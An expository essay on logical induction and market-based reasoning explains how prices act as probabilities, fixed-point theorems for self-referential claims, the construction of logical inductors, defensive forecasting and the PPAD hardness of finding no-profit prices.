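# Self-referential questions and fixed points in market-based models of reasoning

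## Prices as probabilities, and questions about the price itself

A market-based model of reasoning represents a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price, between 0 and 1, is the probability the reasoner gives to the claim. Many small bettors set the prices by trading the shares. A claim can refer to its own price, or publishing a price can change the event that people are betting on. In either case, the right price depends on the price the market posts. There may be one posted price that is also the right price, or several, or none.

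A trader's expected gain shows why a price can serve as a probability. Suppose a share costs p dollars and a trader puts the chance of the claim at q. The share returns q dollars on average, so the trader expects to gain q − p by buying one and p − q by selling one. At a price of 0.30, a trader who puts the chance at 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 20 percent expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Only a trader who puts it at exactly 30 percent has no reason to trade.

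Prices also have to be consistent with one another. A share in a claim and a share in its negation together always pay $1, so if each costs 45 cents, a trader can buy both and get a sure dollar for 90 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used the idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

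Modeling one reasoner as a crowd of bettors is meant to handle uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because anything implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability don't allow a claim to be less probable than something that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any computation, whereas a sensible person who hasn't computed the digit would say 10 percent. The Dutch book standard is too strict for the same reason, because a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner lacks can construct a Dutch book.

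A market offers a weaker standard. A trader in this kind of model is a rule that sets how many shares of each claim to buy or sell at any given prices. One rule might sell shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" whenever they cost more than 10 cents. Another might buy shares in "this program outputs 0, 1 or 2" after the program has done so a thousand times. No single rule has to cover all of mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, gives the intuition for why this works. If prices miss a pattern that a fast procedure can detect, a trader built on that procedure can keep making money from the error. Prices that no fast trader can exploit forever must therefore reflect every such pattern.

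### The response function

A market on human behaviour can affect that behaviour, whereas a market on tomorrow's rain has no effect on the rain. Manifold is an online platform where people trade on yes-or-no questions in the platform's own currency. Many of its users open markets about themselves, such as whether they will finish a draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes how the person who controls the outcome can also watch the price and trade.

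*Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues more broadly that a public price can change behaviour enough to raise the chance of the event, and gives the market on Joe Biden's withdrawal as the clearest recent case. A high price can also lower the chance, when a favourite's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain, or when the visible lead prompts the other side to act. The size of these effects is unknown. Separating the price's influence from that of other news would take natural experiments or statistical methods that, according to the paper, the literature does not yet have.

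The response function f describes this dependence by giving the chance f(p) that the claim is true if its price is p. For rain, f is a constant. A price p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, so that the price is still accurate once its own effect is counted. Such a price is called a fixed point of f, meaning an input that the function returns unchanged. The price in a real market may not be a fixed point. The main finding of *Crowds Believe in You* is that markets on personal goals overestimate how often people achieve them, so f(p) is below p on average.

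Suppose a writer's chance of finishing her draft varies smoothly with the market price p, according to f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the price is 0, she feels insulted, gets to work, and finishes nine times in ten. If the price is 1, she relaxes and finishes three times in ten. Setting p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.9, so the only self-consistent price is 0.5625. At any other price, traders can make money on average. At 0.80, her chance is 0.42 and a seller gains an average of 38 cents per share. At 0.30, her chance is 0.72 and a buyer gains an average of 42 cents.

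Repeated correction also finds the answer here. If a forecaster posts 0.9, sees that the true chance is then 0.36, posts 0.36, and keeps correcting, the sequence runs 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.490, 0.606 and converges to 0.5625. Each error is 60 percent the size of the previous one, with the opposite sign. Convergence depends on the slope of f, so repeated correction can fail even when a self-consistent price exists. With f(p) = 1 − p, that price is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

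If **a claim is true exactly when its price is below 0.5**, then f(p) is 1 for every price below 0.5 and 0 for every other price. No price is self-consistent. Only 0 and 1 could be, since f takes no other values, but the claim is true at a price of 0 and false at a price of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues use this claim to show what can go wrong in a market. Everyone should buy at 49 cents, because a share is then worth a dollar, and everyone should sell at 50 cents, because it is then worth nothing.

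**A claim that is true exactly when its price is at least 0.5** reverses the previous function and has two self-consistent prices, 0 and 1. The claim is false at 0 and true at 1, so either price is perfectly accurate. Nothing outside the market favours one over the other.

The last two claims resemble two well-known sentences in logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) compares. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction whether one takes it to be true or untrue, while the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can be taken either way without contradiction.

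### When a self-consistent price must exist

The smooth example has a solution because of a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910. Suppose a non-empty set of points in N-dimensional space is compact (it includes its boundary and has finite extent) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Then every continuous function from the set to itself has a fixed point. The possible prices of N claims form a cube with sides from 0 to 1, which is both compact and convex.

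For a single claim the proof takes a few lines. Consider the difference f(p) − p.

- At p = 0 the difference is f(0), which is a probability and so cannot be negative.
- At p = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
- If it is zero at either end, that end is a self-consistent price.
- Otherwise it is positive at 0 and negative at 1. A continuous function cannot get from a positive value to a negative one without passing through zero, so f(p) = p somewhere in between.

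In market terms, f(p) − p is the mean gain from buying one share at price p. A buyer can't lose at a price of 0 or gain at a price of 1, so if the mean gain varies continuously with the price, it must be zero at some price from 0 to 1.

The sign argument does not extend to several claims whose chances depend on one another's prices. Nachbar (2022) explains why in *Fixed Point Theorems*. With one price, the line f(p) = p divides the square containing the graph of f, so a continuous graph must meet the line. With two prices, the corresponding plane lies in a four-dimensional cube and does not divide it. Brouwer's theorem still holds in that case but is harder to prove.

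The theorem also doesn't determine how many fixed points there are. If f never rises, then f(p) − p always decreases as p increases and can equal zero only once, which is why the writer has a single self-consistent price. If f(p) = p for every p, every price is self-consistent.

The theorem does not apply to the claim that is true below 0.5, because the claim's response function is not continuous. Just below 0.5 the difference f(p) − p is close to +0.5, and at 0.5 it is −0.5, so it skips zero. The response function of the claim that is true from 0.5 upwards has an equally large jump, but the jump is upward, so the function never decreases. Alfred Tarski proved that any function from the interval [0, 1] to itself that never decreases has a fixed point, however much it jumps.

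One way to remove the downward jump is to have the referee who settles the bet read the price through a slightly noisy instrument, so that f falls in a straight line from 1 at a price of 0.49 to 0 at a price of 0.51. f is then continuous, with a fixed point at 0.5, where the claim comes out true half the time. A more precise instrument makes the line steeper but leaves the fixed point at 0.5. In the limit, the line is vertical at a price of 0.5 and includes every probability between 0 and 1.

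Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 covers this limiting case. It concerns set-valued functions, which assign to each point x of X a set F(x) of points in X. Suppose X is non-empty, compact and convex as before, every F(x) is non-empty and convex, and F has a closed graph. A closed graph means that whenever pairs (xn, yn), with each yn in F(xn), approach a pair (x, y), y belongs to F(x). Then F has a fixed point, which is a point x that belongs to F(x). For the low-price claim, let F(p) be {1} when p is below 0.5, {0} when p is above 0.5, and the whole interval [0, 1] when p = 0.5. Since 0.5 lies in that interval, it is a fixed point.

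The intermediate values are necessary. Nachbar shows that if F(0.5) contains only 0 and 1, there is again no fixed point, because a set of two separate points is not convex.

So Kakutani's theorem solves an amended problem. The original claim is false at a price of 0.5, and the solution at 0.5 belongs to a different claim, whose truth at the threshold is decided by something like a coin toss. People who run a real market could write the coin toss into the rules, but a sentence of arithmetic is already either true or false, so a coin toss can't decide it.

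### Sentences about their own price

One might hope to avoid the low-price claim by banning it. In a market on mathematical sentences that is hard to do, because of a standard result called the diagonal lemma. The lemma applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic. Logicians give every sentence a code number, so that a statement about numbers can double as a statement about sentences. Let φ(x) be any formula about the sentence with code x. The lemma provides a sentence ψ for which the theory proves

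ψ ↔ φ(code of ψ).

Let d(x) be the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the number x for the variable in the formula with code x. The formula φ(d(x)) has some code k. Substituting k for x in this formula gives a sentence ψ, which states that φ holds of the sentence with code d(k). That sentence is ψ itself, because d(k) is the code of the sentence obtained by substituting k for the variable in the formula with code k.

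Let φ(x) be "the price on day n of the sentence with code x is below 0.5". If a computer program produces the market's prices, arithmetic can express this formula, and the lemma supplies a sentence ψ that is provably true if and only if its own price on day n is below 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ψ does not strictly refer to itself, though mathematically it behaves as if it did. The lemma is also called the fixed-point lemma, since ψ is a kind of fixed point of φ. This fixed point is a sentence, and it always exists, but the lemma does not settle whether that sentence has a self-consistent price.

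Alfred Tarski used the same lemma to show that no consistent theory of this kind can contain a truth predicate for all of its own sentences. So the theory can't state the liar sentence, but it can state the low-price claim, because a price is the output of a program.

### Logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues built their market for sentences like these as well as ordinary mathematical ones. Their definition has four parts.

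A *deductive process* releases theorems day by day. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D1, D2, D3, ..., each containing the one before. A typical choice for Dn is the set of all sentences with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers.

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, with a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence.

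A *trader* supplies a trading strategy for each day that converts the prices up to and including that day into buy and sell orders. The orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write down its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. On day n, the trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dn true. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, are bounded below but not above.

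Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 100. Until then, some truth assignments still make the sentence false, and under the worst of them the trader is down $49.50 by day 99. From day 100 onwards, every remaining assignment makes the sentence true, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents times the number of days, which grows without limit.

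A trader can exploit a market even if no proof ever settles the claims it bets on. Suppose the deductive process proves "A or B" but never proves either one alone, and shares in A sell for 20 cents and shares in B for 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 under every assignment of truth values consistent with what has been proved. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

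A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. The paper's central theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, and the proof constructs one by finding suitable prices each day. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

### No-profit prices and self-consistent prices

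The daily prices in that construction are no-profit prices, meaning that the traders' combined orders cannot gain money at those prices however the claims turn out. This condition differs from f(p) = p. For a single claim, let T(p) be the number of shares that the traders together buy at price p, negative if they sell. They gain T(p) × (1 − p) if the claim is true and −T(p) × p if it is false. Both amounts are zero or negative in exactly three cases: the traders' orders cancel out, so that T(p) = 0; the price is 1 and they are buying; or the price is 0 and they are selling.

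If T is continuous, such a price always exists. The price 0 works if the traders sell or do nothing at 0, and the price 1 works if they buy or do nothing at 1. Otherwise T is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals zero somewhere in between. This is the earlier sign argument with T(p) in place of f(p) − p.

Whether a price is a no-profit price depends on what the traders do, so this definition does not use the response function. That function describes how the claim responds to the price, which determines whether a price is self-consistent. The table gives both kinds of price for the three worked examples, with a simple continuous order rule for each.

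| Claim | Combined orders T(p) | Self-consistent prices | No-profit prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| True with chance 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.9 − 1.6p | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| True exactly when its price is below 0.5 | 0.5 − p | none | 0.5 |
| True exactly when its price is at least 0.5 | p − 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

In the second row, the traders correctly buy below 0.5 and sell above it, and they do nothing at 0.5. The market can therefore post 0.5 without any trader profiting, even though the claim is false at that price. A trader who sold at exactly 0.5 would make 50 cents a share, but a continuous rule that sells at 0.5 also sells at slightly lower prices, where the claim is true and the seller loses about 50 cents a share.

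Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision. Traders can see the price, but a small enough change in it barely affects their orders. Without that limit, the no-profit price also disappears. If traders buy one share at every price below 0.5 and sell one at every price from 0.5 upwards, they stand to gain at every possible price. With the limit, a logical inductor that faces a new low-price claim each day gives these claims prices that converge on the threshold.

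A no-profit price can also be wrong simply because the traders are mistaken. Suppose everyone betting on the writer's draft overlooks her reaction to the price and follows the rule T(p) = 0.8 − p. The no-profit price is then 0.8, but her chance of finishing at that price is 0.42. With only one draft, the traders may never discover their mistake. If she opens a market every week and the price stays at 0.8, a newcomer who sells one share each time earns 38 cents a week on average. Once the newcomer's orders are large enough to count in T, the no-profit price has to fall.

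## Setting a price when every order depends on the price

A logical inductor posts new prices every day, and the traders' orders for that day depend on those prices. The prices must be set so that no profit can be made from the combined orders. For a single claim, the sign argument shows that such a price exists. But a market on arithmetic has to set prices for many sentences at once, and a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem for this general case, in a routine they call the market maker.

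The market maker can avoid this circularity because each trader supplies a rule for choosing orders based on prices, rather than a finished order. It can therefore work out what the traders would order at any list of prices before posting one. The remaining steps are to show that a suitable list exists and to find it.

### The price-adjustment map

Let V be a list of trial prices, one for each sentence that the day's orders mention. Let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of sentence φ that the traders together order at those prices, negative if they sell. The price-adjustment map adds each order to the corresponding price and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

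fix(V)[φ] = max(0, min(1, V[φ] + T(V)[φ])).

The map raises the price of anything the traders want to buy and lowers the price of anything they want to sell. It does this by adding a number of shares to a price, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd, but the proof uses only the direction in which each price moves.

The possible price lists form a cube, and the map sends this cube to itself. The map is continuous because the orders vary continuously with the prices, and adding and clipping preserve continuity. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives a list V with fix(V) = V. If the traders buy φ at these prices, adding their order would raise the price of φ unless it is already 1, so it must be 1. Similarly, if they sell φ, its price must be 0. The traders therefore can't profit on any sentence, so their combined order gains nothing in any world, where a world is any assignment of true and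 false to the sentences. This result, the paper's Fixed Point Lemma, covers even worlds that contradict arithmetic, so the market maker can use it without any mathematical knowledge.

Suppose two traders bet on one claim. An optimist orders 0.6 − p shares and a pessimist orders 0.5(0.2 − p). Their orders total 0.7 − 1.5p, so the map sends p to 0.7 − 0.5p, and its fixed point is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.467. At that price the optimist buys 0.133 shares and the pessimist sells 0.133. The optimist gains 7.1 cents from the pessimist if the claim is true and loses 6.2 cents to the pessimist if it is false, so the market maker breaks even in both cases. The price is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.2, the prices at which each trader would stop trading. The weight on 0.6 is twice the weight on 0.2 because the optimist's orders respond twice as strongly to the price.

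When a market has more than one claim, a trader can help set a claim's price without having an opinion about that claim. Let A be a sentence with price a, and let B be its double negation, "it is not the case that A is false", with price b. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who buys b − a shares of A and a − b shares of B, which means buying the cheaper sentence and selling the more expensive one. Suppose the only other trader orders 0.6 − a shares of A. The no-profit prices are then a = b = 0.6. B gets the right price relative to A, although neither trader has a view about B. Garrabrant and colleagues think this division of labour is one reason their method works, since each trader only has to notice one kind of inconsistency.

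Applying the map repeatedly does not always lead to the fixed point. With the optimist's and pessimist's original orders, the prices start at 0, move to 0.7, 0.35, 0.525 and 0.4375, and converge to 0.467. If both traders multiply their orders by ten, the no-profit price is still 0.467, but the map sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so prices that start at 0 alternate forever.

### Searching for the prices

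A fixed point can also be an irrational number. If the only trader orders 0.5 − p² shares, the no-profit price is the square root of 0.5, or 0.7071..., which no program can write out in full as a decimal or a fraction. The market maker therefore accepts any list of rational prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. The tolerance is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10.

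Such a list always exists. A day's orders mention finitely many sentences, so only finitely many combinations of truth values matter, and the largest gain over these combinations varies continuously with the prices. At the fixed point this gain is zero or less, so it stays below 2^−n at all prices close enough to the fixed point, and some of those prices are rational.

The market maker goes through all lists of rational prices in a fixed order, calculates the largest possible gain at each, and stops at the first list where that gain is small enough for the current day. For the trader who orders 0.5 − p² shares, a price of 0.7 allows a gain of at most 0.3 cents, which is small enough up to day 8. A price of 0.707 works up to day 14. The search never computes the fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem is needed only to guarantee that the search will end.

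Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1, the combined order can't gain more than $1 over the whole life of the market. Any other sequence of tolerances with a finite sum would also bound the gain.

### Merging all the traders into one

The market maker protects the market against one stream of orders, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many of them. Adding up their orders could conceal a successful trader, because another trader's unlimited losses could offset its unlimited gains. The total could then stay below $1, as the market maker requires, while the successful trader still exploited the market.

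The construction first lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial f. On day n, it runs each pair's program for at most f(n) steps. If the result is a valid trading strategy, the trader uses it; otherwise the trader orders nothing. Because of this time limit, the construction does not have to determine which programs are efficient, and the list still includes every efficient trader.

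A second routine, the budgeter, limits losses. For a budget of b dollars, it checks every open world, meaning every world still consistent with the theorems released so far. If the trader's past trades had already lost b dollars in some world that was open at the time, the budgeter stops the trader for good. Otherwise it scales down today's order, if necessary, so that the trader's total losses can't exceed b dollars in any open world. Suppose the budget is $1 and past trades have lost 40 cents in some open world. The trader can lose only 60 cents more there, so if today's order would lose $1.20 in that world, the budgeter cuts it at least in half. The scaling factor varies continuously with today's prices, so the market maker can still handle the budgeted trader.

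A third routine, the trading firm, computes a weighted sum of the traders' orders. It includes each trader once for every whole-dollar budget, because nobody knows in advance how much a good strategy has to risk. The kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^−(k+b). The firm can compute this infinite sum in finitely many steps because the kth trader joins on day k and all sufficiently large budgets have the same effect on a given day.

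The weights are small enough that all the budgeted traders together can lose at most $2, since b × 2^−(k+b) summed over all k and b equals 2. Suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. Its possible losses are limited, so one of the budgets is large enough never to restrict its trades. The copy of the trader with that budget has unlimited possible gains. The firm gets a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on the other budgeted traders, so its possible gains are unlimited too. But the market maker sets prices so that the firm can never gain more than $1. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

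By the same arithmetic, the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. This is finite, as the theorem requires, but the market can still misprice a pattern for a very long time if the trader who notices it comes late in the list.

### Why the orders must be continuous

The price-adjustment map has no fixed point if a trader buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise. The map then sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0. A fixed point would therefore have to be 0 or 1, but the map sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. At every price, this trader gains at least 50 cents in one of the two possible outcomes. From day 2 onwards, that gain exceeds the tolerance, so the market maker would search forever for an acceptable price.

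Other traders' orders can sometimes prevent this problem. If a pessimist orders 10(0.2 − p) shares of the same claim, the orders balance at a price of 0.3, where the threshold trader buys one share and the pessimist sells one. The jump matters only if the other orders leave the price close to it. The low-price claim, which is true exactly when its price is below 0.5, gives traders a reason to place orders that keep the price near the jump.

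Garrabrant and colleagues exclude jumps through the operations they allow. A trader can build its orders from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by a quantity that is at least 1. None of these operations can produce a jump. The closest legal substitute for the threshold trader is a ramp such as

max(−1, min(1, 100(0.5 − p))),

which buys one share at prices up to 0.49, sells one from 0.51 upwards, and changes over smoothly in between. The ramp can be as steep as one likes.

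Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs this continuity restriction, or something like it, because no equilibrium price exists when the threshold trader is present. This is a better defence of the restriction than their interpretation of it as limited precision, because computation doesn't require limited precision here. The posted prices are rational numbers, and a simple program can check whether 7/15 is less than 1/2.

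The restriction can take other forms. Garrabrant and colleagues mention set-valued orders, which list all the trades a trader would accept at given prices. The threshold trader could then accept only +1 below 0.5, only −1 above 0.5, and anything from −1 to +1 at exactly 0.5. Kakutani's theorem guarantees suitable prices if the market maker can choose from the set. Suppose another trader orders 0.8 − p shares. The orders then balance only at a price of 0.5, where this trader buys 0.3 shares and the market maker has the threshold trader sell 0.3.

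Set-valued orders allow a sharp threshold, which a continuous rule can only approximate, but the trader gives up control over what happens at the threshold. A trader who insists on selling at 0.5, or who will accept either +1 or −1 there but nothing in between, is still not allowed. The set-valued and continuous versions therefore differ in how steep a rule can be, but both exclude the trader for whom there is no price. This makes the restriction look less arbitrary, although "no trader can exploit the market" then applies only to traders who have accepted the restriction.

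### Defensive forecasting

Statisticians had already used the same idea in a simpler setting. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe a game with three players, Skeptic, Forecaster and Reality. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares Skeptic will buy if the forecast is p. Forecaster then announces p. Finally, Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p).

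The main theorem is that Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing by announcing the no-profit price for S, which exists because S is continuous. This works even if Reality sees the forecast and tries to make it look bad.

*Defensive Forecasting* uses the theorem to turn laws of probability into forecasting methods. Many of these laws have a betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the law fails. The law of large numbers, for example, requires forecasts and outcomes to agree on average in the long run. If the betting strategy is continuous, Forecaster can play against it and produce forecasts that obey the law whatever happens. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory has such a continuous strategy. If so, the ban on jumps is a minor restriction in ordinary forecasting. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extend the theorem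 beyond yes-or-no outcomes in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*.

In a small experiment, Vovk and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, and its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on the frequency of heads. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell fairly quickly and then rose again, with a pause around 0.5.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents the method as a way of correcting past mistakes. In its simplest example, the average forecast only has to match the average outcome. Forecaster adds up all past errors y − p, announces 1 if the total is positive, and announces 0 otherwise. Forecaster therefore starts with 0 and then repeats the previous outcome each round. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T.

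Suppose that the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. The forecasts are then 0, 1, 0, 1. Every forecast is as wrong as it can be, yet Forecaster passes the test perfectly because the test only measures averages. A bettor who noticed the alternation would make money on every round, but Forecaster was not defending against that strategy. The value of withstanding a set of betting strategies therefore depends on how broad the set is. Logical inductors have much stronger properties than this Forecaster because their trading firm includes every efficient strategy. Their knowledge comes from those strategies, and the fixed point adds none of its own.

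Defensive forecasting can also handle jumps by choosing the forecast at random, which the logical induction algorithm does not do. Perdomo and Recht use this method to forecast quantiles, such as the level that an outcome will stay below 90 percent of the time. If Skeptic's function jumps from one sign to the other, Forecaster finds two close points on either side of the jump and picks between them with probabilities that make Skeptic's average order zero. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that this method follows from the continuous one, because smoothing Skeptic's bets over nearby forecasts makes them continuous.

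Against the threshold trader, Forecaster could toss a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.499 and 0.5. The trader then buys at 0.499 half the time and sells at 0.5 the other half. If the outcome doesn't depend on the coin, the trader gains only 0.05 cents a round on average, and Forecaster can reduce that gain further by moving the two prices closer together.

For a claim about the posted price, the outcome does depend on the coin toss. With the low-price claim, the trader either buys a true claim at 0.499 and gains 50.1 cents, or sells a false one at 0.5 and gains 50 cents. Randomizing doesn't help because it works against an opponent who knows the probabilities but not the result of the toss, and whether a claim about the actual price is true depends on that result. Continuity is the more useful assumption for self-referential claims because it limits what the traders can do, whatever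 the claim depends on.

### What it costs to find the prices

A program can find a no-profit price for one claim with little computation. The combined order is positive at one end of the price range and negative at the other, so the program can check the midpoint, keep the half where the sign changes, and repeat. Ten steps locate the price to within a thousandth. Perdomo and Recht note that computing a forecast that has to pass tests based on d features takes time roughly proportional to d.

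With many claims, there is no such shortcut in general. For ten claims priced in steps of one cent, trying every price list would mean checking about 10^20 lists. Better methods exist, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think none is fast in every case.

The relevant class of problems is PPAD. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) defines it using the problem of finding an exact fixed point of a continuous function from an n-dimensional cube to itself. The function is built from straight-line pieces and written as a circuit of simple arithmetic operations, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it has a fixed point. PPAD contains every search problem that an efficient program can translate into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD. Computing a Nash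 equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is a well-known example. According to *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023), even approximate equilibria of two-player games are PPAD-hard to compute if the error must shrink as the number of actions grows, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists.

The market maker's problem is at least this hard. For any function f of the kind in the definition, a single trader could order f(p)[i] − p[i] shares of each claim i at prices p. The price-adjustment map adds the order to the price and gets f(p)[i], which is already between 0 and 1, so the clipping changes nothing and the map is f itself. The no-profit prices are then exactly the fixed points of f, so anyone who could always find such prices efficiently could also solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

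A market maker that allows this trader a small gain must still find an approximate fixed point of f. If the trader can gain at most ε dollars, each price is within √ε of the value that f assigns to it. For example, if the limit is a hundredth of a cent, each price is within 0.01 of that value.

Defensive forecasting faces the same difficulty. A forecaster is weakly calibrated if the forecasts pass smooth tests of whether events happen as often as predicted. Hazan and Kakade (2012) show in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that if a method achieved this with an error that falls as some power of the precision ε, and ran in time polynomial in 1/ε and in the number of possible outcomes, an efficient randomized algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD. Finding self-consistent prices is no easier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a related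 problem, in which predictions change the data they are about, is PPAD-hard.

These results concern the hardest cases. In a market where each order depends only on the price of its own claim, a program can find each price separately by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. Nobody has shown that the trading firm's actual orders are as hard to price as the ones in the proofs. The results also don't show that finding fixed points is harder than the problems in PPAD. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026), which studies firms that choose how much to supply to several markets, relies on a general result that solving a problem in PPAD is enough to find an approximate fixed point of a suitably well-behaved map.

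A market maker who couldn't see traders' rules, and could only ask for their orders at particular prices, would face a different limit, the number of queries needed. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) starts from a lower bound on the number of function values needed to find a Brouwer fixed point. It derives an exponential lower bound for a related problem, in which one side minimizes a quantity that the other maximizes. This bound applies when the permitted error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The number of queries needed for a fixed error is still an open question.

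Randomizing would make the problem much easier. The market maker needs a price p at which the orders gain nothing in any world. Mathematically, this is a variational inequality: find p such that S(p) · (z − p) ≤ 0 for every z in the set, where S(p) is the list of orders and z stands for the world. *Defensive Generation* (2026) explains that finding a single p is intractable even for some very simple S, but that one can efficiently find a random mixture of points that satisfies the inequality on average, up to a small error. The time needed is polynomial in the number of dimensions and one over the error.

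A market on tomorrow's weather in a thousand cities could use this, but a market on its own prices could not, for the same reason that the coin toss between 0.499 and 0.5 failed. The average is taken in each world separately, so it gives no protection when the random choice of prices determines which world is actual. The easier method therefore can't be used for the claims that made the fixed point necessary.

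Even if finding fixed points took no computation, the logical induction algorithm would be impractical. It runs a growing list of programs, and the budgeter has to check the truth assignments that are consistent with the theorems so far. The number of these assignments can grow exponentially with the number of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

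"Logical Induction" also proves that, for any logical inductor, no computable function gives a deadline by which the price of each provable sentence will have risen above a chosen level, such as 99 cents. With such deadlines, a program could decide which sentences have proofs by checking whether their prices had risen above that level by the deadline, and no program can decide that for arithmetic.

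For practical use, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow domain and a limited collection of fast traders, then finding approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. In the example of the optimist and the pessimist with tenfold orders, moving the price by only a twentieth of the combined order each time makes it settle at 0.467 instead of jumping between 0 and 1. The hardness results mean that no such method can be both fast and reliable for every set of traders, unless the common belief about PPAD is wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether such a method would work well for the traders one would actually want to use.

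## A claim that is true only if its own price is low

If a claim is true exactly when its price is below some threshold, no price for it is accurate, although the market maker can always find one at which the traders gain almost nothing. A logical inductor has to keep finding such prices while its traders learn from earlier results. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore study a whole sequence of these claims, one for each day. They fix a rational number p between 0 and 1 and use the diagonal lemma to get sentences χ1, χ2, χ3, ... for which the theory proves

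χn ↔ (the price of χn on day n is below p).

Their Paradox Resistance theorem is that, in every logical inductor, the price of χn on day n converges to p as n grows.

If p = 0.8, the price of χn on day n is very close to 80 cents when n is large. The sentence is true if that price is even slightly below 80 cents and false otherwise. The theorem covers only the price of each sentence on its own day. After day n, that price is a fixed number that a program can recompute, so later prices of χn converge to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false.

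### Traders who keep the price near the threshold

Suppose the price of χn on day n were 0.75 or less on infinitely many days. Those sentences would all be true, so a trader who bought a share at 0.75 would gain 25 cents when it paid $1. If the price were 0.85 or more on infinitely many days, those sentences would be false, and a trader who sold a share at 0.85 would keep the 85 cents.

To exploit the market through these gains, a trader must meet two requirements. Its orders must vary continuously with the price. For example, it can buy a full share at prices up to 0.75, nothing from 0.775 upwards, and a fraction of a share in between. It must also limit its possible losses. A low price makes χn true at once, but the deductive process may take a very long time to prove χn, because the proof has to retrace the computation of the price. Until then, χn is false in some open world, and in that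 world the buyer has lost the purchase price. A trader that bought a share every day could soon have thousands of dollars at risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem by having the trader hold at most one unsettled share at a time. Each day, the trader spends a limited number of steps checking whether the deductive process has settled its earlier purchases. These checks may find a proof late, but they always find it eventually, and then the trader can buy again. This trader never risks more than 77.5 cents and gains at least 22.5 cents on every share. Since there is always a later day when the price is low, its gains are unlimited. A second trader can do the same by selling at high prices. The argument works for any fixed distance from 0.8, so the price must converge to 0.8.

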